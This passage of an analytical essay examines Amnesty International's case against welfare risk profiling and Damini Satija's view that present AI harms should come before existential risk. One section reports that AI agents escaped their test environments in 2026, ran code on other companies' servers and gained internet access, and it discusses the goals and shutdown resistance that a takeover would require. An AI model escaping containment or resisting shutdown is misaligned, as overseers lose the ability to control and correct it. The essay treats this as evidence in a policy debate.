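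The best evidence against step three comes from a system that Amnesty International itself condemns. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, profiled students to find those who wrongly claimed the grant for living away from home. Between 28% and 39% of the students it selected had made incorrect or fraudulent claims, compared with 3.6% to 3.8% in random checks. Amnesty calls this a severe operational failure because more than 60% of those selected had done nothing wrong.

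Random selection does far worse by that standard. DUO's profile led to checks on about two innocent students for each incorrect claim found, while random selection led to checks on about 26. Amnesty therefore can't consistently recommend random checks while rejecting the profile on the grounds that most of the people it selects are innocent.

Amnesty also says that a simple correlation provides no meaningful information about how likely someone is to break a rule, which is false if taken literally. A pattern that keeps holding among new claimants can help an agency decide where to look, even if nobody knows the cause. Amnesty's point that more detection doesn't mean less fraud is stronger, but it matters less to an agency that only wants to recover money it paid by mistake.

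The better argument is that a profile can work and still be unlawful. The Dutch education ministry eventually accepted that DUO's profile was discriminatory, but maintained that it worked better than random selection. Amnesty cites the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who points out that the US Supreme Court has refused to let accurate group averages justify race or sex discrimination, because people have a right to be treated as individuals. But this argument is strongest for suspect grounds such as ethnicity, and a blanket ban also covers profiles that use none of these grounds.

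### Could regulation do the job?

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that works closely with the government, favours what it calls responsible use of profiling. It tested DUO's three criteria against random samples. Age and type of education had no statistical support. Distance from the parents' home did predict incorrect claims, but it was so closely linked to migration background that Algorithm Audit judged it inappropriate too. Applying this regulated approach before DUO used the profile would have ruled out all three criteria without a general ban.

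Amnesty International replies that testing criteria one at a time can miss their combined effect. That is a good objection, though an auditor can also check the error rates of the whole profile. Amnesty also says DUO's failure to document why it chose the criteria should have been enough to disqualify them. Algorithm Audit told Amnesty that its standard already requires a "clear and substantive relationship" between a criterion and the risk. Amnesty finds this too vague and wants agencies to state and test a causal explanation.

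Dutch public bodies are divided as well. In its 2025 framework, the national human rights institute tells agencies to compare a profile with random selection, the comparison Amnesty rejects. In May 2026, a state committee on discrimination and racism sided with Amnesty and called on authorities to replace data-driven profiling with fair alternatives such as random selection. In 2025, the police's scientific advisers recommended that the force stop trying to predict individual behaviour. Police leaders called the advice "understandable" but said they could not ignore developments in AI.

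### What would replace profiling

Amnesty proposes simpler rules, help desks, plain-language guidance, and random checks. Much of this would be worth doing anyway, since claimants who understand a form make fewer mistakes on it. Amnesty also says that fraud investigations should start only from concrete evidence about a particular person. This seems to rule out random checks, unless a check is a routine request for documents and an investigation begins only when the documents show a discrepancy.

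Random checks cost more for each fraud found. Amnesty answers that states must avoid discrimination even when this is expensive, and the EU's top court has refused to accept purely budgetary reasons for unequal treatment. The extra cost seems reasonable for benefit checks, especially if fraud is as rare as some auditors estimate.

The answer works much less well in policing. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a violent partner or ex-partner will attack again, and Amnesty's wording of the ban would cover it. Its record is mixed. It scores between 0.65 and 0.8 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and a leaked document from 2014 showed that it had rated 14 of 15 women who were later killed as facing low or unspecified risk. That may be reason enough to replace it, but police would still have to predict who is in danger to decide whom to protect, even if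 they did so without software.

In welfare, the ban might not cover Serbia's registry, the system that cost Mirjana her benefits, because the registry mainly looks for factual discrepancies and Amnesty International would still let agencies act on those. Amnesty classes Robodebt as risk profiling, but that scheme also worked largely by checking reported income. An agency could stop profiling and still end people's benefits because of a wrong record, unless the law also requires it to hear from them first.

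## Why Satija puts present harms before existential risk

Satija wants governments to address harms like wrongly stopped benefits before addressing existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible catastrophe. She said so most directly just before the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Amnesty International quotes her as saying that the summit should "not be led by speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" at the expense of the people whose rights AI affects most today.

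Her example was Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who the week before had praised AI tools that would "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". Satija said he was neglecting research showing that such systems discriminate and that officials often misuse them. The example shows a government discussing hypothetical catastrophes with world leaders while promoting a use of AI with a record of harm. But it doesn't show that the focus on catastrophes led the government to promote these tools, since Sunak would presumably have wanted to catch benefit fraudsters anyway.

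Two of Satija's colleagues, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam, developed the argument the same week in a PoliticsHome opinion article, *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*. They wrote that talk of existential threats mirrored the industry's own story about AI, and that the summit's guest list came overwhelmingly from a narrow part of that industry. They also feared that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would neglect present risks and study the long-term risks of "frontier models", the most advanced general-purpose systems.

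For the Paris summit of February 2025, Satija reused her Bletchley sentence with one change, telling Amnesty International that governments must not be "swayed by corporate interests" at the expense of the same people. She didn't mention existential threats. A year later, Erika Guevara Rosas, Amnesty's senior director of research, advocacy, policy and campaigns, gave the organization's response to the New Delhi summit in *Global/India* (2026). She called the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at producing binding protections, and she didn't mention existential risk either.

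Satija has never set out her argument step by step, but her 2023 statement and her colleagues' article together give roughly this:

1. Researchers have documented harms that AI is already causing.
2. Existential risk from AI is speculative.
3. Attention to existential risk takes attention away from present harms.
4. The existential framing serves the technology industry.
5. So regulation should begin with present harms.

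The Dutch, French and Swedish welfare cases alone show that present harms are real, and not all of these harms are small or bureaucratic. Satija also named lethal autonomous weapons in her Paris statement, and Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for choosing and attacking military targets.

Many people outside Amnesty shared the rest of this view in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of existential risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives" about such risk unconstructive.

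### Is existential risk still speculative?

Calling human extinction "speculative" can mean that it has never happened, which will be true as long as people exist. It can also mean that there is no evidence about it, which is harder to argue now than it was in 2023.

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their test environments. Katanich (2026) reported in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* that they ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, and gained full access to one. Anthropic, Meta and other companies reported similar incidents. OpenAI improved its security, but in September Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades had not been enough and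 a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November.

The case for existential risk depends partly on the claim that developers may fail to contain what they build, and they have now failed several times. Satija's 2023 wording no longer fits that part of the case. A break-in at another company's servers is also a documented harm, the kind she wants governments to start from. These failures don't show that AI will cause extinction. A model that escapes its test environment would still need goals that conflict with people's, and enough ability to stop them from shutting it down.

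Not all human rights officials share her priorities. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", Katanich reports. He called for red lines and independent verification, and in the same speech attacked the "handful of men" who have almost unlimited power over AI. His position is coherent because the right to life is also a human right.

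Müller and Spielkamp make a more careful version of Satija's objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper by the rights organisation AlgorithmWatch. The organisation says it takes long-term risks seriously, but Müller and Spielkamp object to a calculation in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a practically unlimited number of future people, outweighs every present concern. The 1% is a judgement, usually collected by polling experts, rather than a measurement like how often a coin lands heads.

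They are right that such numbers are uncertain, but the case for worrying doesn't depend on counting future people. A 1% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Someone who thinks the true chance is a hundred times smaller would still get 800,000, and could reasonably want some officials to work on the problem. Governments often have to act on uncertain estimates when a danger has no track record, as with a new virus.

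Müller and Spielkamp also hold that gains elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. That would be a good argument against cutting off a claimant's welfare benefits to prevent extinction, but the dispute is mostly about how officials should spend their time and money, and rights alone don't settle that.

### The lesson of social media

Satija's objection to weighing each new technology's benefits against its risks is also a more general reason to focus on harms. In her 2023 interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, she suggested that this habit had kept people from seeing where social media needed to change and had led to the big platforms' current power.

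She offered no evidence for that last step, and there are other explanations. For example, a social network becomes harder to leave as more of a user's friends join it, and this would have been true however people talked about risk.

Her example also fits poorly with what she said about Bletchley. In the interview she spoke of bad things that are happening "or that we can foresee happening". If regulators should have acted on foreseeable harms before social media companies became so powerful, the same reasoning seems to favour acting early on advanced AI. Satija could answer that social media was already in wide use, so its critics had to extrapolate much less. This distinction is fair, but it weakens as AI companies report more escapes.

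### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on members of the public. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

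The existential headlines worked as expected on existential risk. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. For the distraction claim, what matters is how the same headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
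| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

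The P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses, some of which would look significant by luck.

Six of the seven effects are increases, including the only one that is clearly statistically significant after the adjustment. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, just misses the usual 0.05 threshold and is the best evidence for distraction in the data. The drop didn't recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. That study's unadjusted figures imply a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

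This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses, at least in the short run. But Satija was complaining about a government's agenda. A person filling in a survey can raise both ratings, while the organizers of a two-day summit have to leave something out. Rankings would force a choice, and Hoes and Gilardi did collect some, but in their article they test the distraction claim with the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly interprets the experiments as evidence against distraction of individuals that leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

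### Does it distract governments?

The Bletchley guest list is some evidence that it does. Nolan and Maryam write that "no human rights groups were in the room", but that seems too strong. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, both signed CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) as participants. The signatories agreed, though, that the organisers had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI.

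Funding might also be evidence of displacement. Müller and Spielkamp report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, but they don't show that any of this money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

Nolan and Maryam themselves give a counterexample, in which one government evidently attended to both present harms and existential risk. In the week of the summit, the US government announced its own AI safety institute and an executive order that dealt with AI in housing, policing, health care and the labour market. They praised the order for addressing these areas.

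The later summits are a better test of whether talk of extinction had been keeping human rights off the agenda. If it had, rights should have gained ground once the summits moved on to other subjects, but by Amnesty's own account they didn't. Satija called civil society's participation in Paris "wholly inadequate" and said the organisers had done too little for human rights advocates who needed visas. Guevara Rosas said the emphasis on sovereignty and innovation in New Delhi fed a race for power and economic growth.

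Three summits are weak evidence, but they suggest that commercial and national competition crowds out human rights more than fear of extinction does. Satija's switch from "existential threats" to "corporate interests" fits this explanation.

Dropping existential risk would not necessarily bring attention to welfare either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. But the near-term security risks the Lords had in mind were ones such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation, and acting on those would not help a claimant whose payments had stopped.

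### Whose interests does the existential framing serve?

Satija claimed only that the summit's agenda favoured the industry, not that the idea of existential risk does. Müller and Spielkamp try to explain why the idea would. They argue that it does companies no harm in the near term, because either AI stays under control and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, companies can use their safety research to look responsible without answering for present harms.

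Some of what companies publish fits this. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's leaders propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

But acting on safety concerns does burden companies. OpenAI lost eleven days of work on its most capable models in the autumn of 2026. Many of the people most worried about catastrophe also want to impose further burdens. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, criticises laboratories for developing models in secret in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It argues that developers of the most powerful systems should have to take strong security measures long before release, as nuclear developers do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation SaferAI, graded twelve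 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria to find out what the companies had committed to.

The best-known public warning also came mainly from outside industry. In May 2023 more than 100 AI professors, along with other scholars and some executives, signed a sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped collect the signatures, point out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most signatories were academics who didn't work for AI companies. Even if the framing did help the companies, that would be a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it wouldn't make the risk any smaller.

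### Rules that would serve both aims

Brauner and Chan argue that present and future harms share some causes. One is that developers don't know how to make systems do what they intend. They describe a health care algorithm that was supposed to allocate care by need but used past spending as a stand-in. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed. The worry about advanced AI is similar, except that a far more capable system would be pursuing the wrong target. The other shared cause is pressure to deploy quickly with little accountability, which they also see in the Dutch benefits scandal.

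They therefore recommend independent audits and meaningful human oversight of critical decisions. The communique that CDT and others signed asks for independent testing, redress and legal liability, and describes action on present harms as "critical groundwork" for later risks. The signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. The groundwork argument is a better case for beginning with present harms than Satija's, because someone who takes existential risk seriously can accept it.

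The overlap is only partial, though. Liability gives a company or agency a reason to test first by making it pay for harm. That makes sense for stopped benefits and for a break-in at Hugging Face, but no court could collect damages after an extinction. Brauner and Chan also want governments to monitor who is using large amounts of computing power. This would miss the Danish fraud models, since software that scores claimants needs very little of it. Likewise, a law about benefit decisions wouldn't cover a model that escapes during training. Legislators would need to write separate triggers even if both sets of rules used the same auditors.

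There may also not be enough time to address present harms first. Brauner and Chan cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expected in 2023 that AI could broadly surpass human abilities within five to twenty years. If he is roughly right, governments can't wait until they have fixed the use of AI in welfare before they address existential risk. They could set up audits of benefits agencies and AI laboratories at the same time, which seems more sensible than arguing about the order.

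People who worry about extinction may have a practical reason to cooperate. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They say campaigns centred on existential risk haven't produced sustained public mobilisation.

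### Has Satija changed her mind?

In her published statements, Satija doesn't say how likely a catastrophe would have to be before governments should plan for it, or whether she would support the same audits for AI laboratories as for benefits agencies. She hasn't publicly answered Hoes and Gilardi, or said whether the escapes of 2026 affect her view. Amnesty International has since turned to the kind of models AI laboratories build, but its *Unlawful by design* (2026) criticises generative AI on grounds such as privacy and discrimination.

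She also hasn't withdrawn what she said in 2023. She didn't mention existential threats in 2025, probably because the Paris summit gave her less reason to object to the focus on them, though she may have reconsidered.
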